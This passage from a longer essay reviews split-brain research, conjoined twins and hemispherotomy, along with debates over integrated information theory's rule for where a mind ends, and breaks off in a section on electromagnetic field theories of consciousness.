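No surgeon has transplanted half a brain as Parfit imagined, but since about 1940 surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves in some people with severe epilepsy. This connection, the corpus callosum, is a band of more than 200 million nerve fibres. Cutting it, in an operation called a callosotomy, stops seizures from spreading from one side to the other. Patients usually say afterwards that they feel the same as before, which led Roger Sperry, a brain researcher at the California Institute of Technology, to wonder what so large a structure was for. According to *A little history goes a long way*, he began with cats and monkeys, which also seemed normal after the operation until he restricted what they saw to one half of the brain. In the 1960s he and his student Michael Gazzaniga tested human patients in the same way.

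### The half that cannot speak

The human experiments rely on the brain's crossed wiring. When someone looks straight at a dot, signals from everything to the left of it go to the right hemisphere, and vice versa. Each hemisphere also controls the opposite hand and receives touch signals from it. In most people, only the left hemisphere can produce speech. People with an intact corpus callosum don't notice any of this, because the information crosses between the hemispheres almost at once.

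Sperry and Gazzaniga asked split-brain patients to look at a dot, then flashed a picture to one side of it, too briefly for the eyes to move there. Patients could name a picture on the right. When it was on the left, they said they had seen nothing, yet their left hand could draw the object or pick it out from a collection. A patient known as Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on the left, and could not explain why. The same thing happens with touch. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) gives psychologist Michael Miller's example of a patient who, with closed eyes, can name a comb in the right hand but not in the left. When Miller asks the patient to use the object in the left hand, the patient combs their hair.

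In 1968 Sperry wrote that these patients behave in many ways as if they had two independent streams of consciousness, one in each hemisphere, with no access to each other. Brains do a lot of skilled work unconsciously, so the right hemisphere might not be conscious. But it can follow fairly complicated instructions, and each hemisphere can recognise a photograph of the patient's face. Most people would take such abilities as signs of consciousness in someone who could not speak.

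Donald and Valerie MacKay devised a game in which the two streams seemed to converse. They flashed a digit on the left, and Joe guessed aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to mean "higher" or "lower", until he reached the right answer. One mind may have been guessing while another gave hints, or Joe may have been one person who knew the digit but could not find the word.

### Answers from either hand

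The textbook description was never quite accurate. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by twelve researchers who disagree about how many minds these patients have, lists tasks that patients can do across the midline. For example, patients can tell whether two sloping lines, one on each side of the dot, would meet if extended, and whether two dots flashed one after the other on opposite sides appear to move. Every patient tested could also report, by voice or with either hand, that something had appeared and where. Patients who said they had seen nothing may therefore have meant that they could not tell what it was.

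The strongest challenge to Sperry came from Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*. They used many trials, an eye-tracker and a fixed set of answers to test two patients whose scans confirmed that the corpus callosum was completely cut. The patients had to detect, locate, match or label shapes and pictures, answering with the left hand, the right hand or the voice. If Sperry was right, they should have answered well about a picture on the left only with the left hand. Their scores depended heavily on the side of the screen but not on how they answered. One patient was better at matching pictures on the left and at choosing labels for pictures on the right, and this held when he answered with either hand or by voice.

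The result was the same when patients were highly confident, which suggests they were not relying on unconscious guesses. However, neither patient could compare a shape on one side with a shape on the other. Pinto's group concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one perceiver, who receives two sets of visual information and cannot combine them. A mild version of this would be watching a film with the sound out of sync.

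Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, studied one patient, DDC, in more detail. In the first of two experiments, two shapes appeared for 0.12 seconds and he said whether they were the same. He did well when both were on the same side but no better than chance when they were on opposite sides. Yet he was highly confident on 52 per cent of the opposite-side trials and only 21 per cent of the others, and he remarked that the opposite-side trials were easier. He apparently didn't notice anything missing, and the researchers infer that he experiences one complete visual field, as other people do. But he gave every answer aloud, so if he has two minds, the confidence was that of the one that speaks, and that mind might be just as unaware of the other's half of the screen.

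In the second experiment, DDC saw a square or a circle on one side and then, after a pause, either an X or a question mark. If he saw the X, he was to answer "X", and if he saw the question mark, he was to name the shape. When the shape and the question mark were on opposite sides, he was right 68.7 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that he can combine information from the two sides if he does it deliberately. The score is modest, because someone who saw only the question mark could guess the shape correctly half the time, and it comes from only one patient.

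Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) think that such results are due to cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere passes a hint to the other through the body. A tiny movement of the eyes, the tongue or a facial muscle might be enough to indicate where a picture was, and patients have had years to learn to do this. Pinto and colleagues reply that patients have little reason to learn it, since in daily life they can move their eyes and show everything to both hemispheres. They also estimate that cueing can carry no more than about one bit of information (the answer to one yes-or-no question), which is less than most of their 2017 tasks needed. This is a good reply for the 2017 experiments, but it does not help much with DDC's second experiment, because distinguishing a square from a circle takes only one bit.

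There are two other explanations besides cueing. Surgeons leave the connections deep in the brain intact, and these may carry some visual information between the hemispheres. Each hemisphere also has some control over the arm on its own side, though probably not enough for precise pointing. The three explanations are compatible, and the importance of each may vary between patients.

### The German patients

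A hospital in Bielefeld, Germany, still performs callosotomies on adults, so researchers have been able to repeat the classical tests. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, compared three people whose corpus callosum had been completely cut (NR, TJ and LJ) with a man, BT, who had about a centimetre left at the back. BT's surgeon had meant to cut all of it but stopped because a nearby artery was becoming congested. The patients had to say how many fingers the experimenter was holding up to one side, show where on a hand they had felt a touch, and name objects by feel.

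| Correct answers | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting fingers on the right | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| Counting fingers on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | not tested |
| Showing a touch on the same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Showing a touch on the other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Naming an object in the right hand | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
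| Naming an object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

The complete cuts had the classical effect. TJ insisted that she felt nothing in her left hand, although the same hand could show exactly where the experimenter had touched it. When she could not arrange coloured blocks with her right hand, she blamed her eyesight, but her left hand then arranged them easily. The touch results are the clearest, because TJ did no better than guessing over thirty trials. They also conflict with earlier work by de Haan's group, whose patients could locate touches with either hand.

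Most of the other tests had very few trials, because the researchers stopped when patients became tired or frustrated. NR named three of five objects in his left hand, which is hard to classify as success or failure. The finger test allowed only spoken answers, so it cannot show whether patients would have done better answering with the left hand, which was the point in dispute with Pinto's group. Miller reports a more direct test in *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), a set of conference abstracts from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society. Some of the German patients did a computerised version of the 2017 task with eye-tracking, and he reports finding no sign of a single control system. He gave no scores, so it is hard to say how strongly this counts against the earlier result.

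BT passed every test, which was surprising. The standard view is that each part of the corpus callosum serves the areas nearest to it, so his remaining fibres should have carried vision but not touch. The same team studied brain activity in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, 2025). As Petrova (2025) describes in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*, the researchers scanned four patients with complete cuts and two with partial cuts while they rested, and compared them with 100 healthy adults. After a complete cut, activity in matching areas of the two hemispheres largely stopped rising and falling together. In both patients with partial cuts, this coordination looked normal, even though BT had lost about nine-tenths of the fibres.

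All the German patients still have their deep connections, so these alone were not enough to keep the hemispheres working together. But one weakness in the comparison with BT is that the researchers first tested him almost six years after his operation, whereas they tested the patients with complete cuts after six, 26 and 34 months. Earlier patients with similar remnants had some deficits when tested within a few months, so BT's brain may have reorganised gradually. Patients with complete cuts have shown the classical effects many years after surgery, which suggests that time alone does not repair a complete cut. Nobody tested BT early on, so we can only infer that he recovered.

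### What so few patients can establish

A single case can refute a general claim. BT's case refutes the idea that people lose function in proportion to the fibres they lose. Unless cueing explains their answers, the results from Pinto's two patients refute the rule that patients can respond to a picture on the left only with the left hand. But a handful of cases cannot show what usually happens. Severe epilepsy may have changed these patients' brains long before surgery, and surgeons have cut different amounts, sometimes including the smaller connections between the hemispheres. NR did the block task equally well with either hand, perhaps because he had practised similar tasks in rehabilitation.

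The Italian and German results may therefore both be right. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* describes a patient who kept some two-sided networks after a complete cut, including one in the visual areas, and could match shapes across the midline. Such a patient may have more unity than TJ. De Haan's group recommends giving every available patient the same tests, and the use of Pinto's task in Germany is a start. There is little time, because surgeons now seldom do the operation, and Pinto said in the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017) that the number of patients was falling quickly.

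Studying more patients would still not settle how to infer the number of minds from behaviour. Two minds sharing a body might coordinate so well that they act as one, and one mind with badly integrated information might act as two. De Haan and colleagues suggest asking both hemispheres to choose freely between, for example, four options at the same moment, and to signal their choices by imagining something that a brain scanner can detect. If the choices regularly differed, that would be strong evidence against a single mind. Agreement would be weaker evidence for one, because two hemispheres with the same history might well prefer the same option.

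Synchronised brain activity is not decisive evidence of a single subject either. In a 2026 conference poster, *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, Santander and colleagues reported that activity in the two hemispheres became more synchronised when patients watched a film, which was driving both hemispheres. Two strangers watching the same film would also show some synchrony, though they are separate subjects.

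### One stream, two streams or something in between

The simplest alternative to Sperry's two streams of consciousness is that patients still have one. Pinto and his colleagues take this view, and it fits the patients' ordinary lives, in which they behave as one person and do not usually report a second mind. Supporters of two streams can reply that the two minds seldom have reason to disagree, because they share a body, a past and nearly all their surroundings, and that only one of them can speak.

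Theories of consciousness disagree about whether cutting the corpus callosum produces two minds. Global workspace theory probably predicts two streams of consciousness after a complete cut, because each hemisphere has its own prefrontal areas to broadcast information. Koch thinks that integrated information theory also predicts two minds and that the German results support it. Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory holds that consciousness depends on feedback within sensory areas and not on broadcasting, and it allows one mind to have experiences that it cannot combine. Lamme's supporters point out that when ordinary people watch several moving objects, each hemisphere independently tracks the objects in its own half of the visual field, yet the person seems to see all of them. This is a fair precedent for separate processing within one mind, but these people can also compare what is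 on the left with what is on the right, which callosotomy patients mostly cannot do.

In 2008 the philosopher Tim Bayne proposed that split-brain patients have one stream of consciousness, which switches between the hemispheres. On his view, the patient is conscious at any moment of what one hemisphere is processing, and attention determines which. Bayne could appeal to an experiment from 1972 in which Jerre Levy, Colwyn Trevarthen and Sperry showed patients a face made of two different halves. Patients who had to name the face mostly named the half on the right, and patients who had to find a matching face mostly matched the half on the left, whichever hand they used. They did not complain that the face was peculiar. We would expect these results if consciousness switched to whichever hemisphere the task required.

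The switching view doesn't easily explain tasks that the hemispheres carry out together. In 1989 Steven Luck and colleagues found that callosotomy patients searched a display about twice as fast when the items were spread over both sides, as if each hemisphere were searching its own half at the same time. Bayne could say that this search is unconscious. But the switching view then implies that an awake hemisphere loses consciousness every time attention moves to the other side, even though it is doing the same work as before, and nobody has found independent evidence of this.

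The philosopher Michael Lockwood suggested in 1989 that consciousness could be partly unified, for example in Parfit's patient when only some of the fibres are cut. Someone might see a key on the left and a ring on the right while feeling anxious. They would experience the same anxiety together with each sight, but would not experience the two sights together. On this view, the degree of unity in the mind can match the degree of connection in the brain, which is attractive if some patients can transfer more information between the hemispheres than others.

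Critics object that we cannot imagine what partial unity would be like. Elizabeth Schechter, who defended its possibility in 2014, replied that we cannot imagine having two streams of consciousness either. Neither case has a single point of view from which to imagine it. I think a better objection is that partial unity is hard to tell apart from two separate streams with matching experiences. Deep brain structures may send the same alarm signals to both hemispheres, and each hemisphere may then have its own anxiety. Schechter did not end up defending partial unity, and argued in her 2018 book that split-brain patients have two minds but are each one person.

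### Twins with joined brains

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Canada in 2006, are the reverse case. They are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their thalami. *A Case of Shared Consciousness* (Cochrane, 2020) collects what was known about them. With her eyes covered, Tatiana can say what Krista is looking at, and Krista can report what one of Tatiana's eyes sees. Each can tell where someone is touching the other. Tatiana likes ketchup, and Krista tries to stop her eating it. The Walrus' *How Conjoined Twins Are Making Scientists Question the Concept of Self* adds that when they were babies, a dummy in one twin's mouth could stop the other crying.

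Almost all of this comes from television documentaries, newspapers and the family. When Cochrane wrote, no one had published a thorough first-hand scientific study of the twins. The lack of one matters most for their most remarkable claim, that they talk to each other in their heads. Cochrane suggests testing this by having them silently agree on a number between one and a thousand and then say it at the same time.

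He considers three interpretations:

- The twins have one unified consciousness. This is unlikely, because they argue and have different tastes, and one can sleep while the other is awake.
- They are two subjects who share some experiences. A touch on Krista's cheek would cause a single sensation that belongs to both of them, while the rest of what they experience stays separate.
- They are two subjects who share nothing. Signals cross the bridge and cause a second, similar experience in the other twin.

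The evidence does not distinguish between the second and third. The twins could share a sensation and still react to it differently, as they may have done when Tatiana fell on a sledging trip and Krista said she had felt it but it had not hurt, and they could have separate copies of a sensation and still react in the same way. Scans may not help, since matching activity in two brains could be one large circuit or two similar ones.

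Cochrane argues from a general view of consciousness that the twins share experiences. He thinks an experience is located wherever its content is processed, and that the brain does not gather information in one place to make it conscious. Krista's own thalamus does some of the processing of a pain in her arm before anything crosses the bridge. Tatiana has to use that processing to feel the pain, so part of the pain is literally common to both.

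The argument is weakest where it moves from shared processing to shared experience. If a pain becomes conscious only through wider activity in a brain, as Bayne and others think, the twins could share the early processing and still feel separate pains. Cochrane answers that what makes a content conscious may be widespread while the content itself stays local, and that copying it elsewhere would be wasteful. But brains do contain many copies of sensory information, such as the several maps of the visual field in the cortex. His argument makes shared experience a serious possibility, but I don't think it makes sharing more likely than separate experiences.

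If he is right, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's private boundary is not absolute, because the same experience could belong to two people who are still distinct subjects. We couldn't then count people by counting experiences, and a theory that draws a boundary around each mind would have to allow those boundaries to overlap.

### A hemisphere on its own

Surgeons sometimes go further than a callosotomy and perform a hemispherotomy, usually on a child. They disconnect a diseased hemisphere, or a large part of one, from the thalamus, the brainstem and the other hemisphere, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The child recovers and lives with the other hemisphere. The disconnected hemisphere receives almost no sensory input and cannot control movement, so if it had experiences, no behaviour would reveal them.

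Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, compared electrical recordings from ten awake children before and after the operation, which disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large region at the back in three. They measured how steeply the strength of brain waves falls from slow frequencies to fast ones, a fall that is steeper in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics. After surgery it became steeper in the isolated cortex of all ten children, and did not change significantly on the other side. Compared with recordings from 44 healthy children, activity in the isolated cortex resembled deep sleep, while activity in the connected cortex resembled wakefulness. Slow waves were still present in recordings made up to almost three years after surgery.

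The cause is probably the loss of signals from the thalamus and brainstem. Callosotomy disconnects the hemispheres from each other but preserves these signals, and according to *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation*, it does not make people sleep on one side at a time. Both hemispheres are awake after callosotomy, so each is a candidate for having a mind. After hemispherotomy there may be only one candidate, because the disconnected hemisphere, though alive and electrically active, may have no more experience than a person in dreamless sleep.

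The evidence for this is indirect. People woken from deep sleep sometimes report dreams, and people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, have strong slow waves while they are awake and evidently conscious. Earlier brain-scanning studies disagreed. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) found that activity in the isolated hemispheres of two children resembled that of minimally conscious patients. A later study of more patients found that the hemisphere's networks were intact, and the researchers raised the possibility that it was an "island of awareness" with something like dreams. Colombo's group points out that the same networks can persist in coma and under anaesthesia, so their survival is little evidence of experience.

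The next step would be to measure the perturbational complexity index of the isolated cortex. In some children the nerves from the nose still reach it, and Colombo and colleagues suggest checking whether this cortex responds differently to familiar and unfamiliar smells.

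## Integrated information theory's rule for where a mind ends

Callosotomy and hemispherotomy raise the question of how much connection two pieces of cortex need to belong to one mind. Most theories of consciousness offer no way to calculate an answer, but integrated information theory does. Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin, published it in 2004, and he and his colleagues have revised it several times. They start with features that every experience seems to have and work out what a physical system would have to be like to have such an experience.

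### The six axioms

In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) list six such features, which they call axioms because they think nobody can coherently deny them. They illustrate these with someone who wakes from dreamless sleep and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body.

- Existence: there is an experience. Doubting this would be an experience too.
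- Intrinsicality: the experience exists for the person having it, not for an onlooker.
- Information: it is this particular experience and not some other one.
- Integration: it is a single whole. The person does not see the left half of the room in one experience and the right half in another.
- Exclusion: it has definite limits. It includes the scene in front of the person, not just half of that scene, and not the wall behind their head.
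- Composition: it has a structure. The body is on the bed, for example, and the bed is in the room.

Each axiom becomes a requirement on the physical system's cause-effect power, which a thing has if other things can change it and it can change other things. To be conscious, a set of neurons must affect itself, in a specific way, as a single whole with definite members and an internal structure. The experience is identical to that structure of causes and effects. U. T. Place identified experiences with processes in the brain, but Tononi holds that silent neurons also contribute, provided they could have fired.

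Albantakis and colleagues claim only to infer the requirements from the axioms as a good explanation, not to deduce them. Exclusion matters most for where a mind ends, and it is the least secure axiom. Barrett and colleagues consider it a reasonable assumption, but not obvious from introspection. The person in bed can tell that their own experience stops short of the wall behind them, but not whether a larger or smaller subject that overlaps them is having another experience at the same time.

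### How to find the edge

The theorists use two quantities. Small phi measures how far a set of elements acts on itself as one thing, and it determines which sets are subjects. Big phi adds up the causes and effects inside a subject, and they take it to measure how much consciousness the subject has. The procedure for finding subjects is as follows:

1. Choose a candidate set of elements, such as some of the neurons in a brain, and treat everything else as a fixed background.
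2. Take the state the set is in now, and find the earlier state and the later state of the same set to which it has the strongest causal link.
3. Divide the set into parts, replace the signals between them with random noise, and calculate how much weaker the link becomes. Do this for every possible division, and keep the one that does least damage for the number of connections it cuts. The loss from that division is the set's small phi.
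4. Calculate small phi for every other set that shares an element with this one. Keep the set with the highest value and discard the rest.
5. Remove that set's elements and search what remains in the same way, until nothing is left.

For effects, the loss in the third step is p × log₂(p ÷ q), where p is the probability that the intact set gives to the later state and q is the probability after the division. For example, if p is 0.8 and q is 0.4, the loss is 0.8. If the division makes no difference, the loss is zero and the set is not a single thing. The calculation for causes is similar, and small phi is the lower of the two results. Taking the lower result rules out elements that only send signals to the rest or only receive them.

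Without the adjustment for the number of connections, the least damaging division would often be to split off one element, which would hide a weak join between two large halves. *System Integrated Information* (2022), which introduced this way of calculating small phi, calls such weak joins "fault lines".

Albantakis and colleagues calculated small phi for some tiny simulated networks. In one with three units, a pair had a value of 0.17, compared with 0.13 for all three and 0.04 for one member of the pair alone. The third unit exchanged signals with the pair but was not part of the subject, because including it lowered the value. In a network of six units, the value was 0.15 for all six and 0.27 for four of them. By the rule, those four make up the subject and the other two make up a second, lesser subject, although an observer would see one integrated system of six.

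They suspect that the brain is like this, with a dense grid of neurons at the back of the cortex forming the main subject and the other regions breaking up into many small ones. A network of weakly connected modules, which they compare to the cerebellum, likewise divided into one subject per module. The theory therefore implies that the cerebellum contains many tiny conscious subjects, none of which is the person, rather than no consciousness at all.

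### One mind or two

The rule gives a clear answer for a divided brain if we know the values of small phi. Nobody does, so the values here are invented. Suppose the left hemisphere has 40, the right hemisphere 38 and the whole cortex 45, and every other set has a much lower value. The whole cortex has the highest value, so under the rule there is one mind, and neither hemisphere is a subject in its own right.

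A surgeon now starts cutting the fibres between the hemispheres. If the hemispheres keep their values while the whole's value falls, there is still one mind when the whole is at 41. When the whole reaches 39, the left hemisphere has the highest value, and the rule excludes the whole because it overlaps with the left hemisphere. The search then continues among the remaining elements, which belong to the right hemisphere, and finds a second mind with a value of 38. The right hemisphere's mind counts even though its value is lower than the whole's, because the rule has already excluded the whole.

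Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, simulated a similar operation on a model with two connected groups of elements, standing for the hemispheres. Cutting the connections replaced one main subject with two. But there was also a third, with a much lower value, that included both hemispheres and a deeper element that sent signals to each.

The third subject was possible because the original theory allowed subjects to overlap. A set failed to be a subject only if it lay inside a larger set with a higher value. With the invented numbers, when the whole is at 39, the left hemisphere is a subject under that rule because nothing that contains it has a higher value, and the whole is a subject because nothing contains it. The right hemisphere is not, because it lies inside the whole, which has a higher value. The theorists later ruled out overlap by adding exclusion,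 which changed the number of minds in such a brain according to the theory, without any new evidence about patients.

Under the theory, a mind's boundary can also change without surgery. In another of Tononi's simulations, deactivating the elements that stood for hearing left them outside the main subject, whose phi fell only from 61 to 57 bits. Tononi suggested that something similar might happen when a person is absorbed in looking at something and stops noticing sounds.

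### The patient with a centimetre left

In an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's 2026 meeting, Christof Koch argued that recent split-brain patients fit the maximum rule. He wrote that as a surgeon cuts through the corpus callosum, there must be a point where cutting a few more fibres brings the value for the whole below that of a hemisphere, and one mind becomes two. On his reading, the German patients with complete cuts have passed that point, but BT, who kept about a centimetre of the corpus callosum and passed every test, has not. He adds that BT's remaining fibres connect the back of the cortex, where he and Tononi locate everyday experience.

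This interpretation is consistent, but it was not a prediction about BT. Nobody has calculated small phi for any of these patients, so nobody could have said in advance how many fibres would be enough for a single mind. If BT had behaved like someone with two minds, Koch could have concluded that small phi for the whole brain had fallen below that of one hemisphere. The theory arguably gives more reason to expect two minds, because it typically divides a system where a narrow bridge joins two large halves.

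Miller and Volz think BT's brain reorganised itself after the operation. That would explain his behaviour on any theory that makes consciousness depend on communication, including global workspace theory. It is also compatible with Koch's account, since reorganisation might have raised the value for the whole brain. De Haan's view that the two Italian patients still have one mind after a complete cut is harder for Koch to accommodate. If De Haan is right, either the rule is wrong or the deep connections are enough to keep the value for the whole brain above that of either hemisphere.

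### Minds without gaps

The search continues until every element has been assigned to a subject. Barrett and colleagues describe the result as a tiling of space and time with subjects. Every piece of matter belongs to exactly one subject at any moment, and the boundaries shift as matter moves. Most of these subjects are so slight that Tononi's group calls them "ontological dust". A stone would presumably be a heap of this dust and not a subject itself. Barrett and colleagues suggest using "proto-consciousness" for these slight subjects and keeping "consciousness" for structures rich enough to resemble a human experience.

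Panpsychists usually assume that matter is conscious, whereas Tononi's group derives a similar view from a formula. The theory also avoids the usual combination problem, because small subjects never add up to a larger one. If a larger set has a higher value of integrated information, the smaller sets inside it are no longer subjects.

The rule answers several earlier puzzles. At most one of Unger's billions of overlapping brains is conscious. A choir is not a subject unless its small phi exceeds that of each singer. Two subjects cannot overlap, so the Hogan twins cannot share a sensation in the way Cochrane suggests, and each must have her own. No other theory gives such definite answers to so many of these questions, but they are correct only if the exclusion axiom is true and small phi measures the right thing.

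### Conscious grids

The best-known objection to the theory is that it implies some very simple machines are conscious. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that we can test such a theory only by whether it agrees with common sense about clear cases, such as that people are conscious and stones are not.

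Aaronson then described a system that fails this test, a machine that holds a list of numbers and updates it by multiplying it by a fixed matrix. This operation is closely related to the error correction in a DVD player. He chose the matrix so that, however we divide the list in two, the new values in each part depend heavily on the old values in the other. The machine's integrated information is half of all the information in the list, so with a long enough list it would have more integrated information than any human brain. He added that networks whose elements each have only a few connections can have much the same property.

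Tononi accepted the conclusion and added, in a reply quoted in Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, that even a flat grid of simple logic gates would be conscious. He argued that science often overturns common sense, and that staring at a blank wall is a richer experience than it seems, because the viewer is aware of many places on the wall and how near or far they are from one another. Tononi thinks something physical must account for all these relations, and that a grid has the right structure to do so.

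Aaronson answered that there is something it is like to see a wall, but this does not show that there is something it is like to be one. He also pointed out that a row of gates would have almost no integrated information, even though seeing a rope also involves awareness of an ordered series of places. His strongest point was that Tononi counts the cerebellum's low integrated information as a success for the theory, because nearly everyone agrees that the cerebellum does not contribute to consciousness, but does not count similar agreement that grids are not conscious against it.

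Tononi could reply that people without a cerebellum notice nothing missing, but this would not resolve Aaronson's complaint, because it does not rule out a separate experience in the cerebellum.

Aaronson used an older definition of phi, which left open whether the current version has the same consequence. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, proved that it does for a ring of simple units. Each unit receives input from itself and the next two units clockwise, and switches on if an odd number of the three are on. If the ring has at least eight units and their number is not a multiple of three, its small phi is at least 4 and that of every part is below 4, so under the theory the whole ring is a single subject. When all the units are on, the ring's big phi is more than 26 million with 20 units and at least 1.8 × 10⁴⁶ with 40. A computer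 program checked every step of the proof.

Barrett and colleagues reply that high big phi need not mean much consciousness. If all the gates in a grid are off, they stay off, so the grid's experience never changes and contains only empty space. Mayeux's ring is similar, because units that are all on keep each other on. Barrett's group would replace big phi with several measures, including how much the contents of experience vary over time. This makes conscious grids less absurd, but the grid is still a subject, and their proposal changes the theory, which takes big phi to be the quantity of consciousness.

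Mayeux's proof also concerns an idealised ring, which has nothing around it and whose units have no parts. A ring on a real chip would consist of transistors and atoms, and theorists would have to compare every set of those too. It is therefore unknown whether any real device contains a large subject.

### Dependence on what lies outside

In the example with invented numbers, the left hemisphere's value stayed at 40. The hemisphere was not a subject when the whole was at 45 but became one when the whole fell to 39, though nothing inside the hemisphere had changed. In 2019 the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch argued that this contradicts the intrinsicality axiom, according to which an experience exists for itself. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* describes a smaller counterpart to Schwitzgebel's election, a workshop whose members communicate so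 intensely that the group is conscious and its members are not.

Barrett and colleagues answer that intrinsicality means only that consciousness does not depend on anyone else's point of view, so a system's surroundings can still affect whether it is conscious. This removes the contradiction, but it does not answer Cutter's objection to Sider about the part of a person that is internally just like someone in agony.

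Tononi's group has an answer that Sider lacked. They say the excluded part does not exist for itself, so nothing is there to suffer. *Only consciousness truly exists?* quotes their phrase for such systems, "excluded from existence". But *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body* explains that systems without a maximum exist, at best, from the perspective of another conscious entity. That would include the body as a whole, if the subject is only part of the cortex. Someone who finds it obvious that they have a body, whether or not anyone is observing it, has a reason to reject either the exclusion axiom or this account of existence.

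Under this rule, a tiny change can also split one mind into two. If cutting one more fibre takes the whole's integrated information from 40.01 to 39.99, a single mind that saw the entire room becomes two minds that each see about half of it, although the patient's behaviour might hardly change. Koch accepts this consequence. Bostrom objected that any exact threshold for a second mind would be arbitrary, but this threshold lies wherever the whole falls below one of its parts, rather than at a number someone has chosen, just as a lake becomes two when the water drops below a ridge on its bed.

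The comparison is imperfect, because a lake about to divide is already two bodies of water joined by a trickle. In the theory, a mind may gradually lose relations between the left and right sides of its experience, but it has one subject until the jump and two afterwards. Lockwood's partial unity is therefore impossible under the theory, and anyone who thinks some split-brain patients are in this intermediate condition must reject the exclusion axiom.

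### A quantity that nobody has calculated

Nobody has calculated small phi or big phi for a brain or any other real object. One obstacle is the number of sets to compare. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, which can form about 10⁹¹ sets, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. According to Mayeux, exact calculation is limited to about a dozen units.

In 2019, Barrett and Pedro Mediano described a deeper problem that a faster computer would not solve. The formula requires the probability of each next state given only the present one. But a neuron that has just fired is briefly less likely to fire again, so its next state also depends on what happened earlier. A model of a brain that records only whether each neuron is firing now therefore does not supply the probabilities that the formula needs.

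A more detailed model could treat the neuron's recovery as part of its present state. But the theorists have to compare all possible descriptions, from molecules to whole brain regions and from microseconds to minutes, and choose the one with the highest value. If some descriptions have no value, the highest value is undefined. Continuous quantities such as voltages cause another problem. The formula starts by treating all possible states as equally likely, which makes no sense for a quantity without fixed limits.

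Researchers therefore use stand-ins, the most successful of which is the perturbational complexity index. Barrett and colleagues object to calling it an approximation, because the quantity it stands in for has no definite value for a brain, so nobody can say how close the index is. When researchers compared several other stand-ins in simple simulated systems, the same change often raised some measures and lowered others.

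Barrett's group suggests a formula that depends only on the structure of the system's present state. This might make phi well defined, but it would weaken the emphasis on cause and effect from which Tononi's group derives its requirements.

### The charge of pseudoscience

In September 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called the theory pseudoscience. SelfAwarePatterns' *Integrated information theory as pseudoscience?* (2023) begins its account of that week with the neuroscientist Steve Fleming's complaint about how the science media portrayed the Cogitate results.

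The argument continued in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, when a group of critics called IIT-Concerned said the theory is unscientific because its core claims are untestable. Tononi and colleagues replied that the dispute was a clash between two paradigms, and Alex Gomez-Marin and Anil Seth called for a science of consciousness that would leave such labels behind. Closer to Truth's *critiques of integrated information theory* compares the objections with those raised against the multiverse in cosmology, but adds that the multiverse has more independent theoretical support.

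The charge is too sweeping, because some of the theory's predictions can fail, as the one about sustained synchrony did in Cogitate. The INTREPID collaboration is testing whether switching neurons off completely affects experience differently from leaving them silent. But neither project calculates phi, and nobody knows how to check whether a grid of gates is conscious. Nor can anyone test the maximum rule at present, because applying it to a patient would require values that nobody can calculate.

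Barrett and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the theory, which identifies consciousness with its mathematical quantities, from a weak version, in which researchers look for correlations between consciousness and measures of information in the brain. The weak version is easier to test, but it has no rule for where a mind ends.

### Restating the theory for fields

The theory describes separate elements that change in separate steps, as logic gates do. In the best-tested theories of physics, the basic things are fields, which vary continuously through space and time. If consciousness is as fundamental as mass or charge, as Tononi proposed in 2004, a formula for it should apply to fields. Barrett argued in 2014 for restating the theory in terms of fields. He thought that all the fundamental fields might be able to generate consciousness, but that only the electromagnetic field forms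 sufficiently complex patterns. Neurons would still be essential, because they provide the structure that makes such patterns possible in a brain.

Nobody has yet produced a complete formula of this kind. A field has no ready-made elements, so the candidate subjects would be infinitely many overlapping regions of space. The problem with continuous quantities would also have to be solved first. The brain's electromagnetic field extends beyond the skull, weakening with distance, so the edge of the tissue would not mark where the mind ends. Someone would have to show that the maximum lies in a region inside the head.

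## Theories that identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field

Barrett hoped for a formula that would identify the conscious regions of a field. Most field theorists do not look for one because they think a field is already integrated. A brain consists of billions of separate cells, but its electromagnetic field is continuous, and they believe the unity of experience comes from the unity of the field.

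### How neurons make a field

Every electric charge has a field around it, which pushes or pulls on other charges. In the brain, the charges are mostly on ions (charged atoms), which produce a measurable field when they flow through the membranes of many neurons at once. Pockett (2012), in *The Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness*, traces the process in pyramidal neurons, the commonest type in the cortex:

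1. Another neuron releases a chemical onto a pyramidal neuron's long main dendrite, near the surface of the brain.
2. Channels in the dendrite open and positive ions flow in, which leaves the fluid just outside slightly negative.
3. To complete the circuit, positive ions flow out lower down, near the cell body, and make the fluid there slightly positive.
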